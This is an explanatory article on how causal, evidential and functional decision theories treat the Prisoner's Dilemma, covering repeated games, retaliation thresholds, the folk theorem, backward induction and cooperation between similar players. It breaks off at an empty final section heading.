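# Decision theories and cooperation in repeated and many-player Prisoner's Dilemmas

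## The game and the rules for choosing in it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by choosing a particular act, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both choose it than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation who ran an experiment with the game in 1950, are usually credited with discovering it. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and each must decide whether to confess or stay silent.

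Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Its main theories recommend the same action in most everyday choices but different actions in this game, at least when the two players are alike. So whether two agents cooperate depends partly on how each one chooses, and also on whether they will meet again, what they believe about each other, how they learn, and whether they can commit in advance.

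### The one-shot game

Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other has chosen. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player scores 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, the scores are 1 and 0. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Choosing at random does not help, because a player who cooperates with probability x scores x less on average than one who defects.

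The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a story that fits these numbers. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each would rather have the other's. Suppose that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both keep their caps, each has 1, and if they swap, each has 2. If only one gives up a cap, the giver has 0 and the other has 3. Cooperating therefore means giving up 1 so that the other player gains 2.

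The payoffs have to include everything the players care about. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the usual assumptions: each player wants only its own gain, expects never to be in this situation again, fears no retaliation and has no reputation to protect. If Bill would feel bad about keeping both caps, keeping both is worth less than 3 to him, and he may be in a different game. Neal also warns that "cooperate" and "defect" have moral connotations that don't matter to such players.

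A *best reply* is an act that earns a player the most against a given act by the other player. In this game, defection is the best reply to both cooperation and defection. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are. When only one player defects, for example, any change that helps the player with 0 hurts the player with 3. Flood and Dresher seem to have cared about the game because they doubted that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions, and both players here prefer mutual cooperation to the only equilibrium.

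### Longer and larger games

In their experiment, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. In comments on the draft report, John Nash made a distinction that still matters, between a game with a fixed number of rounds and one that goes on indefinitely.

With a known number of rounds, both players know which round is the last, and each player's payoff is the sum over all of them. With an uncertain number, there is a *continuation probability* δ that another round follows the present one. The first round is certain, the players reach the second with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A player who gets x in every round it plays can therefore expect a total of

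x + δx + δ²x + … = x / (1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, so unbroken mutual cooperation is worth 20 to each player and unbroken mutual defection 10. The payoffs are the same in an endless game in which players value each round at δ times the one before, as people value money less if they will receive it next year. Nash had already recognized that these two interpretations are equivalent.

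A player in a repeated game can make its later moves depend on earlier ones, so it can choose more than a single act. A *policy* is a complete rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history. Two examples are "always defect" and *grim trigger*, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. A policy for two rounds needs one move for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. That makes five choices between two acts, or 32 policies. For three rounds there are more than two million policies.

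Settling on a whole policy at the start often leads an agent to the same choices as picking the best act each time its turn comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) cites Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem that, for players who remember all their own past moves, a plan is optimal exactly when it is optimal at every point of decision. The two approaches can differ when players forget. In a well-known example, a driver gets 0 for taking the first exit from a motorway, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both, and he knows that he will be unable to tell the exits apart. Planning ahead, he can only decide to turn at every exit or at none, so he decides to drive on, for a sure 1. Once he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be either, so turning now seems to be worth 2 on average. If he therefore turns, he does so at the first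 exit and gets 0.

The game also extends to more than two players. Each of n players holds one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and returns m to everyone, the contributor included, where m lies between 1/n and 1. Suppose that k of the other players contribute. Then

- contributing leaves a player with m(k + 1);
- keeping the unit leaves the same player with 1 + mk.

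Keeping is better than contributing by 1 − m, however many others contribute. But if everyone contributes, each player has nm, which is more than the 1 each has if nobody does. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with four players and a pot that doubles, so each dollar contributed brings every player 50 cents (m = 0.5). A player loses 50 cents by contributing, but if all four contribute, each ends with two dollars instead of one. The two-player dilemma is a special case. With n = 2 and m = 2/3, the four payoffs are 5/3, 4/3, 1 and 2/3, and subtracting 2/3 and multiplying by 3 turns them into 3, 2, 1 and 0.

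### Three decision theories

Defection dominates cooperation in the one-shot game, but dominance may not settle what a player should do when its own choice is evidence about the other player's.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it chooses the act that, taken as evidence, gives the most reason to expect the best outcome. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) illustrates the difference with the old example of a lesion that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. One can compare how smokers and non-smokers fare on average, and smokers will fare worse, if only because more of them have the lesion. One can also compare how people would fare if someone made them all smoke with how they would fare if someone stopped them all, neither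 of which would change who has the lesion. An EDT agent evaluates its own acts by the first kind of comparison, and a CDT agent by the second.

In the one-shot game the thing a player is unsure about is the other player's act, s. Write u(a, s) for the payoff from doing a when the other does s. The other player is out of reach, so a CDT agent gives s the same probability whichever act it considers:

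CDT value of a = Σ P(s) · u(a, s).

An EDT agent uses the probability of s given that it does a:

EDT value of a = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s).

Both sums run over the two acts open to the other player. The first formula relies on the players being isolated from each other. When an act does influence what follows, a CDT agent takes that influence into account. For example, a student who studies because studying makes passing more likely is reasoning causally.

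*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is more recent. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat an agent's decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. An FDT agent chooses as if setting that output everywhere the procedure runs. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work and both are adding 6288 and 1048, nobody can coherently imagine one showing 7336 and the other something else.

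Now let the other player be an exact copy, with the same way of reasoning and the same information, in another room.

A CDT agent assigns some probability q to its copy cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2q, and defection is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Defection is worth 1 more whatever q is, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. An agent that expects its copy to defect still defects, because q is then near 0, which makes cooperation worth about 0 and defection about 1.

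For an EDT agent, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, and defecting is conclusive evidence that it defects. Cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1. The agent cooperates, and so does the copy. (A less than perfect copy can also be enough, if the evidence is strong.)

An FDT agent asks what its procedure should output, given that both players run it. Both get 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so the FDT agent also cooperates.

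EDT and FDT agents do the same thing here for different reasons, and those reasons lead them to act differently in the lesion case. Suppose that smoking is pleasant and does no harm in itself. An EDT agent, on the simplest reading of the theory, still refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion, unlike a copy, does not run the agent's decision procedure. FDT requires a map of what depends on a procedure's output, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The map is obvious for an exact copy but far from obvious for a stranger who has read some of the same books.

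The causal side argues that cooperating is a sign that the copy cooperates but does not cause it to, so a player who cooperates gives up 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents this argument with some sympathy. The other side can answer that the payoffs 3 and 0 never occur between exact copies, and that a gain nobody could collect is a poor reason to settle for 1. Neither argument has settled the dispute. Neal, who sides with CDT on the dilemma, counts fifty-seven years of debate without consensus over the closely related Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor takes the place of the copy.

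MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an FDT agent chooses a policy without first taking its observations into account. This feature is separate from FDT's treatment of copies, though the two are easy to confuse. They illustrate it with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. CDT and EDT agents that see the million take both boxes, since the money is already in plain view. But the predictor usually foresees this, so such agents average $11,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the thousand whenever it sees the million averages $990,010. Choosing act by act does worse here, even though the agent forgets nothing, because the predictor responds to the policy.

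An FDT agent's cooperation with its copy does not come from choosing policies. In the one-shot dilemma a player observes nothing before it moves, so a policy is the same as an act. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of CDT that chooses policies. Such an agent leaves the thousand behind but still defects against its copy, because its policy has no causal effect on the copy's.

Game theory, as most textbooks present it, follows CDT without much discussion. A rational player is usually defined as one who picks a strategy that maximises its expected payoff given its belief about what the others will do, and who uses the same belief to evaluate every strategy, as in the CDT formula above. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote that, to a player, the acts of others are "just facts about an uncertain world", on a par with chance events and natural disasters. Nash equilibrium involves the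 same assumption, since it is defined by what a player would gain by changing strategy *alone*. The textbook conclusion that rational players defect in the one-shot game therefore depends on assuming that a player's own choice is no guide to the other's. This assumption is often reasonable for two strangers, but it is the point in dispute for copies.

### Beliefs without a single probability

Both formulas require a probability that the other player will cooperate. An agent that knows almost nothing about the other player may have no good reason to pick 0.4 over 0.6. Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for cases where an agent assigns no single probability to what it is unsure about. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that an agent may refuse to name a number because it sees clearly that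 its evidence doesn't support one, rather than because it is confused.

A *set-valued belief* represents such a state by a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent then needs a rule for choosing. With the simplest rule, *maximin*, the agent calculates each option's expected payoff under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

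An agent is offered a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The agent believes only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. The ticket has an expected gain of 1.1 if the probability is 0.7 and an expected loss of 0.1 if it is 0.3. A maximin agent declines the ticket, because declining is worth 0 in every case. It also declines a second ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if the ball is not red, because the worst case is again an expected loss of 0.1. An agent that maximized expected gain using a single probability would not decline both, because either red or not red must have a probability of at least 0.5, and the ticket on that result has an expected gain of at least 0.5.

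The same maximin agent will, however, buy both tickets if they are offered together. The worst case for one ticket is the best case for the other, so the pair costs 2 and pays 3 whatever the ball's colour. A maximin agent avoids exposure to a probability it doesn't know, but it will take a gamble whose parts make up for each other.

### What an agent does and how well it fares

An agent's theory and beliefs determine its act, but its payoff also depends on the other player. Two CDT agents who are copies of each other get 1 each, and two EDT agents who are copies get 2 each, but that alone doesn't show that EDT is the better theory. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 against its copy and 0 against a defector, while one that always defects gets 1 against its copy and 3 against a cooperator, so which of them fares better depends on whom each one meets.

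Sjölander complains that writers on decision theory often declare that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes judging a theory by the utility that would result if it were imposed on a whole population, by schooling or by policy. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use the utility an agent could expect on average if it faced the same problem repeatedly. Both measures are explicit, but they may rank theories differently.

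Some causal decision theorists deny that an agent's payoffs show whether it chose rationally. They say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that getting rich in it does not make an agent rational. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a problem can be rigged in favour of any rule, even one that picks the first act in alphabetical order. They deny that a predictor does this, because it rewards agents for what they will do, regardless of how they decide. Causal decision theorists also reply that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition that leads to higher payoffs, even though the act it later produces is irrational. A defender of CDT can therefore grant that a pair of EDT copies earns twice as much as a pair of CDT copies, and still hold that each EDT agent chose wrongly.

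## Cooperation through retaliation in later rounds

A CDT agent defects in the one-shot game because its act cannot affect the other player's. In a repeated game, the other player can retaliate in later rounds, and a CDT agent counts the resulting loss as a consequence of defecting now. It may therefore cooperate purely out of self-interest, even with a stranger who reasons nothing like it. EDT and FDT agents count the same losses, so retaliation can make all three kinds of agent cooperate.

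### The grim-trigger threshold

Suppose that the other player uses grim trigger. A player who always cooperates gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round gets 3 and then faces a defector for the rest of the game. The best it can do from then on is to defect as well, for 1 a round, so its expected total is 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

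2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and so

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

A player who defects gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals one when δ is 1/2. At δ = 0.4, the expected number is two-thirds, and the expected payoff is 3.33 from cooperating and 3.67 from defecting. At δ = 0.8, the expected number is four, and cooperating yields 10 compared with 7 from defecting.

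Delaying defection doesn't help, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same however many have been played. If defecting in the first round doesn't benefit a player, defecting in the fiftieth doesn't either.

Two grim-trigger players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. Their threat is also credible, because once somebody has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply is to defect. This makes the equilibrium *subgame perfect*, meaning that the players' policies are best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the policies would never produce.

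*Tit-for-tat* is a milder policy, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who alternately defects and cooperates against it gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth 3/(1 − δ²). This is less than the 2/(1 − δ) from steady cooperation if δ is above 1/2. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat therefore deters defection at the same threshold as grim trigger, but with other payoffs it may need a higher one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses 5, 3, 1 and 0 and finds a threshold of 1/2 for grim trigger but 2/3 for tit-for-tat, because one round of punishment deters less than endless punishment.

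Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem, which Rasmusen (2005) explains in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once and the other retaliates, each then alternates between payoffs of 3 and 0. The second player gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on by retaliating, or a steady 2 by letting the defection pass, which is the same comparison as before. If δ is above 1/2, letting it pass is better. So when the threat of retaliation is strong enough to deter defection, a tit-for-tat player would rather not carry it out. For these values of δ, two tit-for-tat policies form a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame perfect one.

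The threshold of 1/2 applies to a player who is certain that the other uses grim trigger. Suppose instead that the player assigns probability q to grim trigger and 1 − q to the other always defecting. Compared with defecting, starting with cooperation loses 1 if the other always defects and gains (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) if the other uses grim trigger. At δ = 0.8 that gain is 3, so cooperation does at least as well as defecting if q is at least 1/4. If the player thinks the two policies equally likely, the gain must be at least 1, which requires a δ of at least 2/3.

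### Many equilibria

Permanent cooperation is only one of the equilibria. Permanent defection is another, whatever δ is, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The *folk theorem* describes the range of other equilibria. It concerns each player's average payoff per round, which is 1 − δ times its total payoff. A pair of averages is *feasible* if some mixture of the four outcomes would produce it. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest average the other player can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player can guarantee at least 1 by always defecting.

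*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the theorem for subgame perfect equilibria. For any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of two players more than their minimax payoff, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs for every δ close enough to 1. The players must be able to see each other's past moves and coordinate on a public random signal, such as a coin toss. Without the signal, they can still get as close to those payoffs as they like. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition so that the players can reward those who carry out a punishment. In a group, a return to general defection also hurts players who have done nothing wrong.

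The players' average payoffs can be very unequal. If one player always cooperates while the other defects in two rounds out of every five, their averages are about 1.2 and 2.4. This can continue forever in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1, because the exploited player would get only 1 by refusing to cooperate.

Equilibrium analysis can rule cooperation out, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the dilemma, which has the same threshold of 1/2. Below it, the players defect in every round of every equilibrium. At 1/2, many more equilibria appear at once, including permanent cooperation. But above the threshold, the analysis permits cooperation without predicting it. Rasmusen even calls it meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game.

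Garrido-Merchán applies this to experiments in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. If two such programs end up cooperating, the result is evidence about which equilibrium they selected, and so about the programs more than about the game. In Garrido-Merchán's view, the programs' memory and discount factor matter at least as much as their learning rule. Programs that cannot remember earlier rounds cannot retaliate, so their only equilibrium is mutual defection, while a single bit of memory is enough for grim trigger. If programs defect at δ = 0.4 and cooperate at δ = 0.6, the reason may be only that the threshold for cooperation lies between those values. Two learning rules can be compared only in programs with the same memory and discount factor.

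### People against a grim-trigger computer

If one player's policy is fixed and the other player knows it, the other player only has to find their own best policy against it. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer that used grim trigger. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, so the threshold for δ was again (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 1/2. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. The participants read the computer's rule, had to pass a quiz on it, and could see on the screen what the computer would choose in each round. To earn the most points on average, they had to cooperate in every round when δ was above 1/2 and defect in every round when it was below.

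| | Students, online | Online workers | Students, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Highest value of δ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Games in which cooperation was best | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| First-round cooperation at δ = 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| First-round cooperation at the highest δ | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Participants who made no mistakes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Participants who ever cooperated after defecting in the same game | 52% | 54% | 60% |

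People did respond to δ. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that when inexperienced people play each other, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 raises first-round cooperation only from about 46 to 56 per cent. Knowing the opponent's policy seems to have made people respond much more strongly. But cooperation rose gradually with δ, with no jump at δ = 1/2, and about half of each group still cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.4. Risk aversion cannot explain their cooperation, since it would make people defect more.

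Cooperating after one's own defection is plainly a mistake against a computer that always defects once the participant has defected, because it earns 15 points instead of 30. Less predictably, many participants cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently betting that the game was about to end, although the chance of its ending was the same after every round. Between two thirds and four fifths of each group did this at least once. In the third group, 86 per cent would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game. A CDT agent that calculated correctly would follow the threshold, but the threshold is a poor guide to how people play, even when they know their opponent's strategy.

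### A known last round

If the players know which round is the last, retaliation no longer sustains cooperation. Both defect in the last round because no later round follows. In the round before, both know that they will defect in the last one whatever happens now, so a defection can't be punished and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. Two players who know that they will play exactly ten rounds get 10 each, half of what they can get when ten is only the average number of rounds.

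Rasmusen points out that players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium of the finite game, not only in the subgame perfect one. Although defection dominates in a single round, "always defect" does not dominate other policies in the repeated game. Against a grim-trigger player in a ten-round game, always defecting earns 12, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 21. The argument for always defecting therefore depends on what each player expects the other to do, and it can fail when the players face Knightian uncertainty about each other.

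Players can reason back from any round they know the game cannot go beyond, even if they don't know exactly when it will end. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn uses this against the folk theorem in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. He says people are surely certain that they will play at most a million times in their lives, so their game is finite and the theorem does not apply to them.

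People who doubt that defection is sensible in long games often cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which tit-for-tat won. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to limits on the allowed strategies, which removed the equilibrium of pure defection and left many of pure cooperation. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the finite game, defecting strategies eventually wiped out cooperation, though some cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

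### Doubt about the other player

A slight doubt about the other player can stop backward induction. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, Row is almost certainly an ordinary player who wants points, but Column assigns a small probability ε to Row being able to play only tit-for-tat. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that Row is ordinary, and they defect until the end. An ordinary Row therefore has a reason to play tit-for-tat too. Column can then expect tit-for-tat from either kind of Row for most of a long game, and does well to cooperate.

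With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, their calculation implies that Row is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 8/ε rounds remain. If ε is 0.1, this threshold is 82 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds Row plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 918. In some equilibria Column occasionally defects during these rounds. But the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in almost every round. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, and cooperation may last much longer than the bounds guarantee.

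Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is ordinary, provided that Row isn't sure Column knows it. Row then plays tit-for-tat hoping to deceive Column, and Column profits by acting as if deceived. Backward induction requires *common knowledge* that Row is ordinary, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Similarly, in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman proved that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

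Some experimental evidence supports the 1982 model. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller had people play games of fixed length with a known probability that the opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat. People cooperated more when that probability was higher, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that the model predicts behaviour well.

However, the result depends on what kind of unusual opponent the players think they might face. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that theorists can obtain any outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless game by choosing a suitable kind of irrational opponent, however small the probability of meeting one. Kreps and colleagues found a similar problem in a second model, in which each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake. That game has an equilibrium with cooperation until the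 last few rounds, but it also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. To predict cooperation, a theorist therefore has to specify which doubts the players have, and sometimes also which equilibrium they expect.

### Limited memory

Neyman's earlier *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) supports cooperation in another way, by limiting how complicated the players' policies can be. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can represent such a player. Each state determines a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

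Consider a game of 100 rounds between two grim-trigger machines. A machine could gain 1 by defecting only in the last round. Defecting for the first time in round 99 gains 1 and then loses 1, and starting any earlier loses more than it gains. But to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, a machine has to count the rounds, which takes 100 states. If neither player can have more than 99 states, neither can improve on grim trigger, and cooperation in every round is an equilibrium even though the game has a known end.

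This result assumes that neither player can get around the limit. One more state would let a player exploit the other's inability to count. The result is therefore more useful for simple programs than for agents that can easily count.

### Spohn's change of values

Spohn, who accepts CDT, finds none of these answers satisfactory. He thinks cooperation in a long game is clearly rational, and that if it is rational for people, it must be even more so for perfect reasoners. He calls it a "scandal" that no theory of rationality yet explains this without relying on some failure of reason. This complaint is somewhat unfair to Kreps and colleagues, whose ordinary players reason perfectly well and only doubt each other.

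Spohn's own proposal begins with a guest deciding how to get to a dinner party. The guest knows that after plenty of wine he will think it safe to drive home. If he plans around that later judgement, he should take his car. But he is sober now and rejects that judgement, so he orders a taxi both ways. Spohn infers that agents regard some of their possible states of mind as better than others, and that they should evaluate a later choice from the better state.

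Spohn then applies this to the repeated dilemma. At the start of the game, a player may believe that its choice in the fifth round will match the other player's. If it is sure of this, cooperating in that round looks worth 2 and defecting 1. But when the fifth round comes, a CDT agent must treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, and defecting looks better by 1. Spohn regards this later view as a trap, like the guest's judgement after the wine. He argues that a rational player who foresees the trap should change its values so that cooperating in each later round is worth as much to it as it seemed at the start. If both players do this, they cooperate, and their choices match as they expected. The new values also apply in the last round, so backward induction cannot start from defection there.

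Spohn has to assume that seeing the trap is enough to change a player's values, and that both players believe from the start that their later choices will match. He admits that the argument still needs a formal treatment. Spohn objects to outside rewards and punishments because they avoid the dilemma by changing the payoffs, but the same objection can be made to his own argument, since a player who has come to value cooperation more no longer has the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. He answers that the new values come from the player's own rationality, but they still change the game.

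Players who expect no connection between their choices also find their belief confirmed, because they keep their old values, defect, and see nothing to change their minds. Spohn says that rational players should start from the belief that their choices will match, but he gives little reason why they must. An EDT agent with that belief would not have to change its values, because it would count the expected match as a reason to cooperate when the round came.

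## Cooperation because the other player is similar

An EDT agent that expects the other player to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate even if the two meet only once and cannot retaliate later. The other player doesn't have to be an exact copy, and how similar it must be depends on the payoffs.

### The matching threshold

Let the *matching probability* p be the probability that the other player's act is the same as the agent's own. An agent that cooperates gets 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2p. An agent that defects gets 1 with probability p and 3 otherwise, which comes to 3 − 2p. An EDT agent therefore cooperates when

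2p ≥ 3 − 2p, that is, when p ≥ 3/4.

At p = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.7 the two figures change places. (An agent that cannot settle on a single value for p needs another rule, such as maximin.)

This calculation assumes that a match is equally likely whether the agent cooperates or defects. More generally, the other player cooperates with probability c if the agent cooperates and with probability d if the agent defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2c and defecting has one of 1 + 2d, so the agent cooperates when the difference c − d, called the *dependence* Δ, is at least 1/2. If a match has the same probability p either way, Δ equals 2p − 1, so a Δ of 1/2 corresponds to a p of 3/4.

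An agent can be confident that the other player will cooperate and still defect, if it thinks the other player's choice depends little on its own. Suppose an agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability c = 0.95 if it cooperates and d = 0.85 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 2.7, so it defects. An agent with c = 0.55 and d = 0 cooperates, because cooperating is worth 1.1 and defecting is worth 1, even though it expects the other player to defect on it almost half the time.

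### Two Newcomb problems side by side

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) derived a general form of this threshold while arguing that the two problems are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners can take a thousand dollars that he sees in front of him. If he leaves it, he gains nothing by doing so, but his partner receives a million. Each prisoner therefore gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the player gets the million if and only if a predictor expects him to leave his own thousand.

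Lewis argues that this difference is inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome would be good evidence of what the agent does. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The replica may be a poor one, and the most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

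Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis shows that the evidential and causal calculations disagree when the probability of a match, averaged over the two acts, exceeds (1 + r)/2. With his dollar amounts this threshold is 0.5005, so they disagree even if the replica is barely more accurate than a coin toss. In the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting is worth 1 to the defector and the other player's cooperation is worth 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4. Below the threshold both calculations favour defection. Lewis concluded that nobody could dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, because real Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common".

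In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) treats Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma and applies results from game theory to it. He recommends taking one box if the problem recurs indefinitely and both boxes if it comes only once. But retaliation sustains cooperation in the repeated dilemma, so the analogy holds only if the predictor responds to the agent's earlier choices rather than just predicting accurately.

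### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a different argument for cooperation, based on the idea that reason gives everyone the same answer. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) gives the example of two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country who divide 507 by 13 and both get 39 without any contact. He argues that if the dilemma likewise has one rational answer, all rational players will find it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers mutual cooperation, and therefore cooperates.

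Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too. Randomizing does not help them. If two such players both cooperate with probability x, and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, each has an expected payoff of 1 + x, which is highest when x is 1.

Hofstadter answers the objection that this is a belief in voodoo by saying that nobody's choice influences anyone else's. A child who finds a mistake and changes 49 to 39 learns what the other children's envelopes probably contained all along, and does not imagine the answers in them changing at that moment.

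Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends, each of whom sent in one move to play against all nineteen others. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0, so an EDT agent would need a p of at least 5/7 to cooperate. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter had hoped that most would cooperate, but fourteen defected, earning $43 each, and six cooperated, earning $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to name him as a defector.

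One friend, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone else thought as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, predicted that a third of the group would cooperate, and worked out that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. He treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about what the others would do. CDT and EDT disagree about whether to use the decision itself as evidence when choosing.

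Hofstadter's argument has a gap here. A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players reach the same answer and say that the answer is to defect. Their agreement favours cooperation only if each player may decide by comparing "we all cooperate" with "we all defect", and a causal decision theorist rejects that comparison.

### A shared procedure instead of a correlation

FDT permits the comparison only for players who run the same decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this from mere correlation with another calculator example. The sums displayed by a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are connected in a way that their colours are not. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

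Suppose that the other player runs the agent's procedure with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does. For an FDT agent,

- cooperating is worth 2s + 2(1 − s)q;
- defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − s)q.

The terms with q cancel, and the agent cooperates when s is at least 1/2. This is the evidential threshold for Δ, except that an FDT agent counts only dependence from the shared procedure. Two siblings who reason differently may still make the same choice nine times out of ten because their parents taught them both to be generous. An EDT agent that knows only this figure cooperates with its sibling, while an FDT agent defects.

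FDT requires an agent to imagine logical impossibilities. A deterministic procedure can have only one output for a given input, so considering the other output is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians manage to reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may turn out to be necessarily true.

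### Whether to defect against a copy

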